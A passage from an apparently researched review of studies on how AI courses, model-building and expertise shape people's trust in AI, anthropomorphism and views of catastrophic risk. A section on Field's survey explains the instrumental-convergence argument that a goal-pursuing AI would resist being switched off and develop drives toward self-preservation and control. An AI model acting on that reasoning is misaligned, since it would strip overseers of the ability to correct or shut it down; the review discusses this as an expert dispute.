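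In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from the variation in a model's answers. One said that seeing a bunch of different answers would make them think the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the variation human, because a person asked the same question ten times would also phrase the answer differently. People who know that a model's output is partly random can evidently still disagree about whether the model seems like a machine.

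Several participants trusted the model more when its answers agreed, but answers can agree and still be wrong. One question was which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive has a sister. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print as an example begin by naming Keira.

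### The case against human-like wording in lessons

The Raspberry Pi Foundation wants teachers to avoid suggesting to students that AI has a mind. It argues that human-like language may lead students to believe that AI has intentions, and distract them from the people who design it and decide how to use it. It therefore recommends that teachers say a smart speaker "receives input" rather than "listens". The foundation adds in its guide that young people who see AI as human report feeling emotionally connected to it, which could make them easier to manipulate. It accepts that human-like stories can help pupils understand topics such as the tides, but considers them especially risky for AI, which people already present as close to human intelligence.

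This case depends on words affecting beliefs, but experiments with adults have found little sign that they do. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two online health services. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description. Overall, people were no more likely to trust that product than the other. Hou and colleagues also found that human-like wording made little or no immediate difference to 815 readers' views of AI.

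Horowitz's *In AI We Trust?* describes a study at Worcester State University in which 200 undergraduates read about AI in either technical or human-like language. They answered questions before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. The researchers predicted that technical language would raise trust and human-like language would lower it, the reverse of the usual worry. The conference abstract reports no results.

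The companion video increased mind attribution, but its narrator used human-like words and also made claims about models, such as that they can show empathy. The result is therefore a stronger reason for teachers to avoid saying that a chatbot cares about its users than to avoid the word "learns". Children at the Italian fairs heard "learns" without becoming more inclined to say that the AI had emotions. The machine video did not lower mind attribution, so careful wording may only keep a lesson from raising it.

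These findings don't refute the foundation's advice, which is meant for children and for teaching that lasts much longer than one video or reading. The foundation says only that its lessons will help "if we are correct in our approach". But a description can avoid human-like words and still be wrong. The guide's sample wording for teachers says that a language model takes a user's prompt and "compares it to a vast dataset of text". A model normally replies using the weights that training produced, without looking anything up in the training text. Students who learn the guide's version could come to believe that the model searches its data, as some of the teenagers who built babyGPTs did.

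Technical knowledge does not always prevent anthropomorphism either. In a comment under the foundation's article, Jan Ander points out that the founders of AI were very good at mathematics but still chose the name "artificial intelligence" and asked whether machines can think.

### Vigilance without building

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people an experience close to training a model without having them build one. About half of the 274 American adults in the study acted as a language model in training. They guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the better of two replies, while a score showed how well they were doing. The rest watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or choose a certain hotel.

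People who had played the model had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched the video (p = .045). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The players' resistance to persuasion may not have come from understanding how models are trained, because the exercise also taught them how language models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

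A warning can have a similar effect without explaining how models work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Their beliefs changed 48 per cent less than those of participants who saw no warning, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

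In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about risks reduced trust in language models for health questions by 0.45 of a standard deviation. It did not make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI, but those who knew more about AI did gain confidence. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people act on warnings about it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin that also suggests this. After short lessons, people relied on a model when it performed well and were more cautious when its output was doubtful.

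Explaining how AI works therefore seems more likely to affect how people handle a suspicious answer or a sales pitch than whether they think the system has a mind. If teenagers who build a chatbot get better at catching its false answers, building it may have contributed little, since a five-minute video or a two-sentence warning might have helped them as much.

If people attributed less of a mind to AI after building it, that would be stronger evidence that building has an effect, because explaining how AI works has seldom produced such a fall on its own. But workshop instructors may also tell children that a robot has no feelings. In the Dutch experiment, 12 minutes of such remarks produced a difference between the two groups that was far larger than the change in children's answers after any workshop. A fall after a workshop could therefore be due to these remarks rather than to building.

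## Adults who correct a model or take an AI course, and what happens to their trust

Anyone who trains a classifier spends a lot of time finding and correcting its mistakes. Two groups of researchers have tested parts of this experience on adults, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, correcting a system lowered people's trust in it, while in the other, people became much more willing to use a system once they could change its output.

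### Fixing a system's mistakes

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 American adults 90 photographs in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn boxes round the human faces in them. About half the participants only said whether it had got each photograph right. The others also corrected it, deleting boxes with no face in them and drawing boxes round faces it had missed. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

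No model was actually learning. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 per cent, stay at 80, or fall from 90 to 70. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

People who corrected the system trusted it less than those who did not (p < .01), by a little under half a standard deviation, and thought it less accurate. This was true whether or not the system improved, even though participants generally noticed when it did. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to gain trust in a system that improved after they corrected it. They suspect that making corrections made the mistakes more memorable. Redrawing a box also takes more work than agreeing with the system, and people may have resented that.

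In the first experiment, only the group that made corrections believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the effects of correcting and believing separately by adding two groups. One corrected the boxes without hearing that the system would learn, and the other heard that it would learn but only marked pictures right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who made corrections were more inclined to think the system had got worse, but this effect was barely significant. Their trust was not significantly lower, although the paper's abstract suggests it was. The researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups, so this isn't an independent replication. The evidence that corrections lower trust still comes mainly from the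 first experiment.

The 2026 paper also reports two experiments with a real, deliberately flawed classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The classifier listed the five words that had counted most towards each decision, and some participants rewrote the list. Rewriting it had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 online workers or the 94 computer science students. Participants in every group thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

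Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arose because mistakes were clearer in one task than in the other. A missed face is plainly an error, but people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but only the text classifier showed reasons for its decisions, and we can't tell from the experiments which of these factors mattered.

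### Adjusting a forecast

"Algorithm aversion" is people's tendency to abandon a forecasting formula once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control over the forecasts would reduce this aversion. In the first study, 288 people predicted how well 20 real high school students had done on a mathematics test, using facts about each student, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

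Only 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, but 76 per cent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. A second study, with 816 people, found that the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference: 71 per cent chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 points and 68 per cent when the limit was 2, compared with 47 per cent when they couldn't change them. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate on average, because more of them used the model.

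In these two studies, control over the model changed what people did, but Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences in how much confidence people had in it. A third study, with 818 people, did find a difference. After a first round of forecasts, participants learned their average error. Those who had been able to adjust the model then had more confidence in it relative to themselves than those who had to accept its forecasts, and more of them chose to use it unaltered in the next round (30 per cent against 12 per cent). However, the people without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how poor their own judgment was.

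### Why the results point in different directions

Participants in the face experiment could see every mistake and had to correct it. People predicting test scores didn't know at the time whether the model was wrong, and adjusting its forecast was optional. Changing a forecast from 62 to 67, for example, let them act on a hunch without drawing attention to an error. The researchers also measured different things. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust by asking whether participants agreed with statements such as "The system performs reliably", while Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured reliance by recording whether people used the model. A person can think a system makes a lot of mistakes and still be happy to use it if they can step in.

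Training a classifier involves both visible errors and control. A child whose rock paper scissors program keeps missing "scissors" sees an obvious mistake, and then has the satisfaction of fixing it. We therefore can't predict from these experiments whether the child will trust the program more or less. The participants also didn't train a model. Those in the first set of experiments only thought they might be training one, and those in the second knew they were changing individual forecasts without changing the formula.

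The same reasoning could apply to language models, although the systems in these experiments were much simpler. People who correct a chatbot's dates might remember its errors, while people who adjust its tone might only become more comfortable with it.

### Courses for adults

Studies of courses are less controlled than these experiments but closer to what educators do. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a free online course that ran in English and Greek from April to June 2025. It had eight units of short videos, quizzes and live sessions on subjects from machine learning to search engines. For their assignments, participants listed the AI applications they used and judged whether one of them deserved trust, but they did not train models.

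Positive attitudes towards AI rose from 3.79 to 3.87 on a five-point scale (p = .031), and negative attitudes did not change significantly. Participants agreed more strongly afterwards that AI is exciting and that they were impressed by what it can do. Explanation seems to have left people slightly more impressed here, although Weizenbaum had expected it to make programs less impressive.

Of the 343 people who registered, 305 answered the first questionnaire and 169 finished the course and answered the second. The analysis compares each finisher's two sets of answers, so dropout can't have produced the rise among finishers. But it can't show how attitudes changed among the other 136, who may have left because the course bored them or put them off AI. A drop of only a tenth of a point in their attitudes would cancel the gain across all 305. Smaller courses can keep track of a larger share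 of their participants. In the public course described in *We Are AI* (2025), 30 of the 34 people who answered the first survey also answered the second. Their ratings of their own understanding, which don't measure trust, rose from about 4 to about 6 out of 10.

*Fostering AI literacy in pre-service teachers* (Bilbao-Eraña and Arroyo-Sagasta, 2025) reports on an eight-hour session that taught future primary school teachers in Spain the basics of AI, including how systems learn from data. The session included practical exercises, but the paper describes it as concept-driven instruction, not a course in training models. Afterwards, the students said they knew more about AI, viewed it more favourably and were more comfortable with its use in recruitment. Their ratings did not change significantly on any of the trust questions.

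That last result is weak evidence about whether the students would believe a chatbot, because a student could become much more suspicious of AI's answers without changing any response to the trust questions. Those questions were about how important various policies and education are for increasing trust in AI, and how much the students trusted bodies such as universities, governments and social media companies to make sure AI is used well.

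Sixty students answered before the session and 48 afterwards. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers could compare only the group averages. Dropout alone could therefore have shifted the results, as it could have in Druga and Ko's study. If the 12 missing students had averaged one point lower than the rest on a question, their absence would have raised the group's average by 0.2 points.

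The largest change in trust comes from a ten-day Python course in Seoul. Han, Lee and Ham (2025), in *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days*, studied humanities and social science students who wrote short programs, asked ChatGPT to do the same tasks, and compared the results, but did not train or configure a model. On a five-point scale, their agreement that ChatGPT is "believable" rose from 1.5 to 3.7, and that it is "trustworthy" from 1.7 to 3.5. They also agreed more strongly that AI has consciousness (1.8 to 2.4), can reason (2.9 to 3.7) and can feel compassion (1.4 to 2.1). Their concern about privacy rose as well.

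The abstract gives the number of participants as 23, but only 17 of the 31 enrolled students answered both questionnaires. The true number may be even lower, because every published average is a multiple of one fifteenth, allowing for rounding, as it would be if 15 people had answered. Dropout is still a smaller problem here than in the Cypriot course, because trust rose so much. To cancel the rise, the students who answered only the first questionnaire would each have had to lose several points of trust, but if they started as low as the others, they had less than one point to lose.

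There was no comparison group, so it is harder to say what caused the rise. The students spent ten days with a tool that wrote working code for beginners, and they could run the code to see whether it worked, so their increased trust in ChatGPT as a programming assistant may have been reasonable. Oddly, before the course they hardly found ChatGPT believable, yet agreed strongly that they planned to keep using it (4.1). Perhaps they already used it for tasks where they could check the results.

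### Intelligence, feelings and taking advice

In the Seoul course, trust and anthropomorphism rose together, but *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) shows that lowering one would not necessarily lower the other. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

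People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice considerably more often, while those who thought it more capable of experience followed it slightly less. People also rated separately whether ChatGPT was conscious. The data were about 50 times more likely if these ratings had no relation to taking advice than if the relation was positive.

Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT tended to say that they trusted it more in general (r = .25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but they didn't follow its advice more than other participants did. From the questionnaire alone, it would have seemed that people who see a chatbot as conscious also depend on it more.

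These are correlations, and nobody in the study received any teaching. Still, they suggest that persuading people that chatbots have no feelings may do little to stop them from following bad advice. Beliefs about chatbots' competence seem to matter more. After an hour of tasks on paper at the Italian fairs, children became more willing to say that AI can learn and decide. If the adult pattern holds for children, which nobody has shown, those tasks could make them more willing to accept a machine's advice.

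### Lower trust and better-placed trust

People may trust a chatbot less because they have become better at spotting its mistakes, or because they have become suspicious of all its answers. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, and the person accepts 90 of them. Two different courses could each bring this down to 70:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
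|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| After a course that lowers trust | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| After a course that improves judgment | 45 | 25 | 70 |

After one AI course, people might reject more good and bad answers alike, while after another they might reject mostly bad ones. Responses to a question such as "How much do you trust chatbots?" could easily show the same fall in trust after either course. Judgment can also improve without a fall in trust, if people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

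We can't tell these outcomes apart in any of the three courses, because the participants only filled in questionnaires about themselves. The same is true of the middle schooler who called a deliberately false chatbot trustworthy.

Honeycutt and colleagues knew the true accuracy of their face detector and concluded that correcting its mistakes made people underestimate it. If they are right, the drop in trust made people's view of the system less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues knew the students' real scores. In the second round of their third study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unaltered and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 points. These people had chosen their own method, but the first two studies, which assigned people to conditions at random, also found that control over the model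 led to smaller errors. The added reliance was therefore justified overall, though this doesn't show that people could tell which individual forecasts to change.

Checking whether people trust the right answers requires a record of each answer they accept or reject. Chen and colleagues recorded this for Theta's answers and found that the machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers, half of which were right. Colombatto and colleagues also recorded it. Their "ChatGPT" advice came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. Calculations from the published averages suggest that when the advice contradicted participants' first answers, they switched to it roughly 60 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent, so those who trusted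 the advice more had little to gain from it.

Researchers could randomly assign people at a workshop either to train a model or only to use one. At the end, they could give everyone the same task, with advice from a real language model on questions it sometimes gets wrong. If the gap between the two percentages were wider among those who trained a model, that would show that training had improved their judgment. If both percentages were lower by the same amount, training would only have made them more suspicious.

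## Surveys comparing people who know or build AI with the public

The people in these workshops and courses trained models for a few weeks at most. If training models changes how people see AI, the change should be easiest to find in those who have done it for a living for years.

Surveys can compare people who know or build AI with the public, but using AI, knowing about it and building it are different things. Someone who talks to a companion app every night may not know how it produces its replies. A philosopher may understand training well without having trained a model, and a researcher who builds image classifiers may rarely talk to a chatbot.

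### People who use AI a lot

In July 2023, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans to what extent they thought ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Frequent users saw more consciousness in it. The researchers had expected them to see less, because someone who uses it often will "kind of see it as a tool", Colombatto told Imprint, a University of Waterloo newspaper, in *Tool or conscious entity?* She pointed out that use might make ChatGPT seem more conscious, or people who already thought it conscious might use it more.

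Two thirds of the participants rated tools like ChatGPT above 1 on a 100-point scale, where 1 meant that such a tool clearly had no conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly did. Imprint reported that these participants believed the tools have some degree of consciousness, which makes the belief sound stronger than it was. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question in 2024, as part of their study of whether people take ChatGPT's advice, 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or less.

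In the 2024 study, participants also said how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as the companion app Replika. Social AI use predicted how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, but chatbot and voice assistant use did not. The study estimated that someone who used a companion app every week would rate ChatGPT about 22 points higher than someone who had never tried one. The 2023 result may have come partly from people who used companion apps as well as ChatGPT, or it may have been specific to that sample. Heavy users of social AI also followed ChatGPT's advice less often, so they were not simply more credulous about AI in general.

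These correlations can't show which came first, but experiments that vary people's exposure to AI can. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) is about exposure. In a 2023 paper that Colombatto and colleagues cite, the same three researchers found that seeing as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. The advice study included a small test of the same idea. About half of the participants, chosen at random, rated ChatGPT only after answering 40 questions with its supposed help. They gave it an average of 24.2 for consciousness, compared with 18.7 among those who rated it first (p = .045). The result is borderline, and a Bayesian analysis of the same data found no real evidence of a difference.

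The behavior people observe in a system probably also affects how they see AI. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some groups rated language models' cognitive abilities lower after working with Theta, which kept contradicting itself.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 1,530 American adults from four generations rated a simulated language model. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found it less human-like, less conscious and less competent than older people did, and trusted it less. Young adults tend to use chatbots more than their elders, so if use alone made AI seem conscious, they should have given the highest ratings. But generations differ in many other ways, and a single survey can't show whether the youngest group's scepticism will last as they age. All four generations anthropomorphised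 the system more when it spoke its answers aloud as well as displaying them.

### People who know more about AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most of their seven studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests. In four polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

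In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not using it at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). Each extra correct answer went with a rating about 0.05 lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. The same pattern appeared when 401 online workers reported how often they had used tools such as image generators and ChatGPT, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology and desire for autonomy. This suggests that the first result wasn't just due to more knowledgeable students being more conscientious about essays.

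Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical, and so feel awe, when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as predicting how funny a joke is. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how a program might do this without a sense of humour. People who knew less were keener to use AI, and their ratings of it as magical helped to explain this statistically. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were keener to use it.

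Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test, and their answers on every other scale average out to the middle. If attentive people mostly want a human for the human-seeming tasks and a machine for the rest, random clickers will seem to favor AI more than attentive people do for the human-seeming tasks and less for the others. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the result for undergraduates held when the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check.

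A comparison of 27 countries also avoids the problem. In countries with more AI talent, fewer people agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Doubling a country's talent score was associated with a drop in agreement of about six percentage points, or just under four after adjusting for health, education and income. But the score is based on things like AI jobs and programming activity, so it describes a country's specialists, not the survey respondents.

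These findings fit Weizenbaum's remark that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains how it works. But Tully and colleagues compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test the effect of teaching them. People who finished the online course run by Kasinidou and colleagues were slightly more impressed by AI afterwards. People can also find AI magical without seeing a mind in it.

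In a survey of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI thought it less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity, but were more willing to use it. This correlation among the public doesn't show that learning about AI makes people less afraid, and someone can fear AI's effects on humanity without expecting a catastrophe.

### Whether researchers think AI could feel

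Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals and to 825 American adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own. These are the median answers:

| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
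|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The researchers were a little more sceptical about current systems, but they were less likely than the public to think that AI will never have experiences (p < .001). Overall, the two groups' forecasts of when AI would have experiences did not differ significantly. People who have built AI for years therefore don't seem to conclude that it could never feel.

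Disagreement within each group was much larger than the gap between the two groups. The average estimates for 2100 were 61 per cent among researchers and 58 per cent among the public, with a standard deviation of about 35 points in each group. Specialists have not settled the question either. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* mentions a separate survey of experts, whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that conscious AI could exist by mid-century.

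Researchers and the public differed more clearly on what a machine would need in order to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers didn't think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. A good lesson would teach this distinction between thinking and feeling. The researchers may have learned it from their work, or it may be one reason the work appealed to them.

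Only 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part. The invitation emails mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so people with strong views on AI consciousness had no special reason to reply. The sample also covered AI researchers in general, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate study of people who develop the most advanced systems.

### What people inside AI expect from it

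Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect far more from AI than American adults do, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

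According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public answered the survey in August 2026. The summary also reports that both groups had similar views of what AI can already do, and that the researchers attributed the gap in expectations to different experiences of AI's capabilities.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. But these figures reflect experience of using AI, not training it. Anthropic also employs many people who don't train models, and someone who expects rapid progress has more reason to apply for a job there.

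The two groups had different expectations, but in both, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. These questions covered capabilities and jobs, so the answers don't show how people felt about what they expected. Someone who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 might look forward to it or dread what else such a system could do.

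Experts and the public are far apart on whether AI will be good for people. Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, about its surveys of both groups. The published summary calls the gap "night and day". The experts were very optimistic, while the public was increasingly worried that AI would erode human abilities and that nobody could control it. People were still willing to use AI for everyday chores, which is similar to Tully and colleagues' finding that people can fear AI and still be willing to use it.

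### AI as a tool or as an agent

Experts who are optimistic about AI's benefits may still think that it could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, whereas LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent. All three have spent decades building AI, so building it evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view.

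The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers that Field cites. It questioned thousands of researchers who had published machine learning papers, and roughly 40 per cent of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent. AI Impacts published the survey in January 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that researchers might well answer differently today.

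Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, to find out what explains the disagreement. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms from machine learning and AI safety research.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

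The main question is whether a capable system would have any reason to resist people. If it only carries out instructions, switching it off is no harder than switching off a lamp. But if it pursues a goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This applies to almost any goal, and safety researchers call the general tendency instrumental convergence. The system doesn't need to fear anything, just as a chess program with no feelings about its queen still protects it because losing it makes winning harder.

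The agent view therefore attributes planning and goals to AI, but not necessarily experience. In Field's survey, 57 per cent agreed that some present or future AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about, and this belief had little connection with their other beliefs about AI. A lesson that AI has no feelings does not address whether it can have goals, but a teacher who says that AI is only a tool and will never have goals is taking a side in a dispute among experts.

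The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least .25. At that minimum, answers to one statement explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers to the other. Many respondents also held views from both clusters. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

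### How much rests on "scalable oversight"

In Field's survey, only 15 per cent of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Safety researchers use the term for ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

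But only 23 per cent of the respondents, about 26 people, were familiar with the term, so the 15 per cent is about four people. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from about 5 to 35 per cent.

A few professional safety researchers may also account for much of the gap. The published averages of their answers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were apparently seven of them. On the statement about turning AI off, they averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the people familiar with scalable oversight, about four of the other 19 in that group agreed, or 21 per cent. The difference between 21 and 41 per cent would no longer be statistically significant in groups of this size.

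Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, which also supported Field's study. People who join such a fellowship generally take the risk seriously already, and they learn AI safety terms there. Their answers are therefore little evidence of whether explaining scalable oversight to a sceptical engineer would change that engineer's view of AI risk.

The survey also asked about terms from ordinary machine learning, such as logistic regression, a basic classification method. These terms are closer to what someone learns by training models, and Field reports that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about them. The 14 people from industry were the most inclined to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. If this pattern held in a larger sample,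 people who build AI commercially would be the least concerned of the three groups, but the reason would still be unknown.

### How builders can differ although building changed nobody

A selection effect could produce such a gap without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computing graduates, 300 are worried about an AI catastrophe and 700 are not. Some take jobs building AI and the rest do something else. Ten years later, they all hold the same views they held at graduation.

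Suppose first that worried people tend to avoid the work, so that 10 per cent of them take jobs building AI, compared with 40 per cent of the others. That makes 30 worried builders and 280 unworried ones. In a different world, worried people go into AI because they want to make it safer. There, 60 per cent of them become builders, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A survey would find the following:

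| | Builders who are worried | Non-builders who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people avoid building AI | 30 of 310 (10%) | 270 of 690 (39%) |
| Worried people join to make it safer | 180 of 320 (56%) | 120 of 680 (18%) |

Building AI can appear to reassure people if those who are less worried are more likely to take the job, or to alarm them if those who are more worried are, even if it does neither. Both kinds of selection probably happen, and their balance may differ between companies. Selection can also happen later, if people who become worried resign and surveys of builders include only those who stay.

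Selection can also happen when people decide whether to reply. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed took part, and they had to accept a consent form that mentioned AI safety before they began. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 builders, 300 of them worried, and 12 per cent of the worried builders reply but only 6 per cent of the others. With 36 worried replies and 42 unworried ones, 46 per cent of respondents would be worried, compared with 30 per cent of all the builders invited.

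Researchers could learn more by questioning the same students before they first train a model and again after several years of work, and by comparing them with similar students who went into other kinds of programming. If an oversubscribed machine learning course chose students by lottery, comparing the winners with the losers would amount to a randomised experiment.

### Pay, professional identity and reading

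Even if builders changed their views after starting the job, training models might not be the reason. They also earn a living from AI, which gives them a motive to think well of it. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues offers slight evidence of this. Researchers and the public barely differed on when AI might have experiences, a question with no obvious bearing on researchers' income. They differed much more on rules that could restrict researchers' work. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. Immediate regulation of such systems had the support of 66 per cent of the public and 41 per cent of researchers.

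Besides self-interest, different views of the danger could explain the gap. The public was more likely (59 per cent against 46) to think that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them, and people who see a greater danger have more reason to want rules. Financial interest can also encourage belief in risk, since a safety researcher's job depends on there being a risk worth studying.

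Professional identity could affect people's views of AI risk through what they learn to accept as evidence. Field quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI risk from a philosophical one. Engineers start from problems they can see in existing systems and ask which might get worse. Philosophers are more willing to use thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems that don't exist yet. Someone trained as an engineer might reject an argument about instrumental convergence because it comes without experiments. One of Field's respondents complained that a text about the near future of AI extrapolated "naively from a graph". A student who spends a weekend training a classifier learns a few of an engineer's skills but gains little of the professional identity.

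People who know the vocabulary of AI safety may worry because of what they have read, or they may have read it because they were already worried. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it explains about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

Field tried to test the effect of reading by randomly assigning participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which is a poor substitute for years of reading, so the result doesn't show that reading has no effect.

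Tully and colleagues found less fear among people who knew more about AI, while Field found more concern among people who knew more about AI safety. These results need not conflict, because the tests covered different knowledge. Tully and colleagues asked about topics such as where companies use algorithms and how those algorithms work, while Field's safety terms come from arguments about systems more capable than people. Someone who trains a classifier to recognise unicorns learns a good deal about data and errors, but unless a teacher brings it up, the exercise doesn't raise the question of whether a much more capable system would let people turn it off.

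## Attempts to change beliefs about catastrophic risk

No published study appears to have measured how seriously people take catastrophic risk after having them train a model. Researchers have used talks, articles and headlines to try to change beliefs about this risk. Several programmes teach adults to train models and survey participants before and after, but mostly about skills and careers. Any view of how training a model would affect beliefs about catastrophic risk therefore rests on indirect evidence and on argument.

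### A book talk at Harvard

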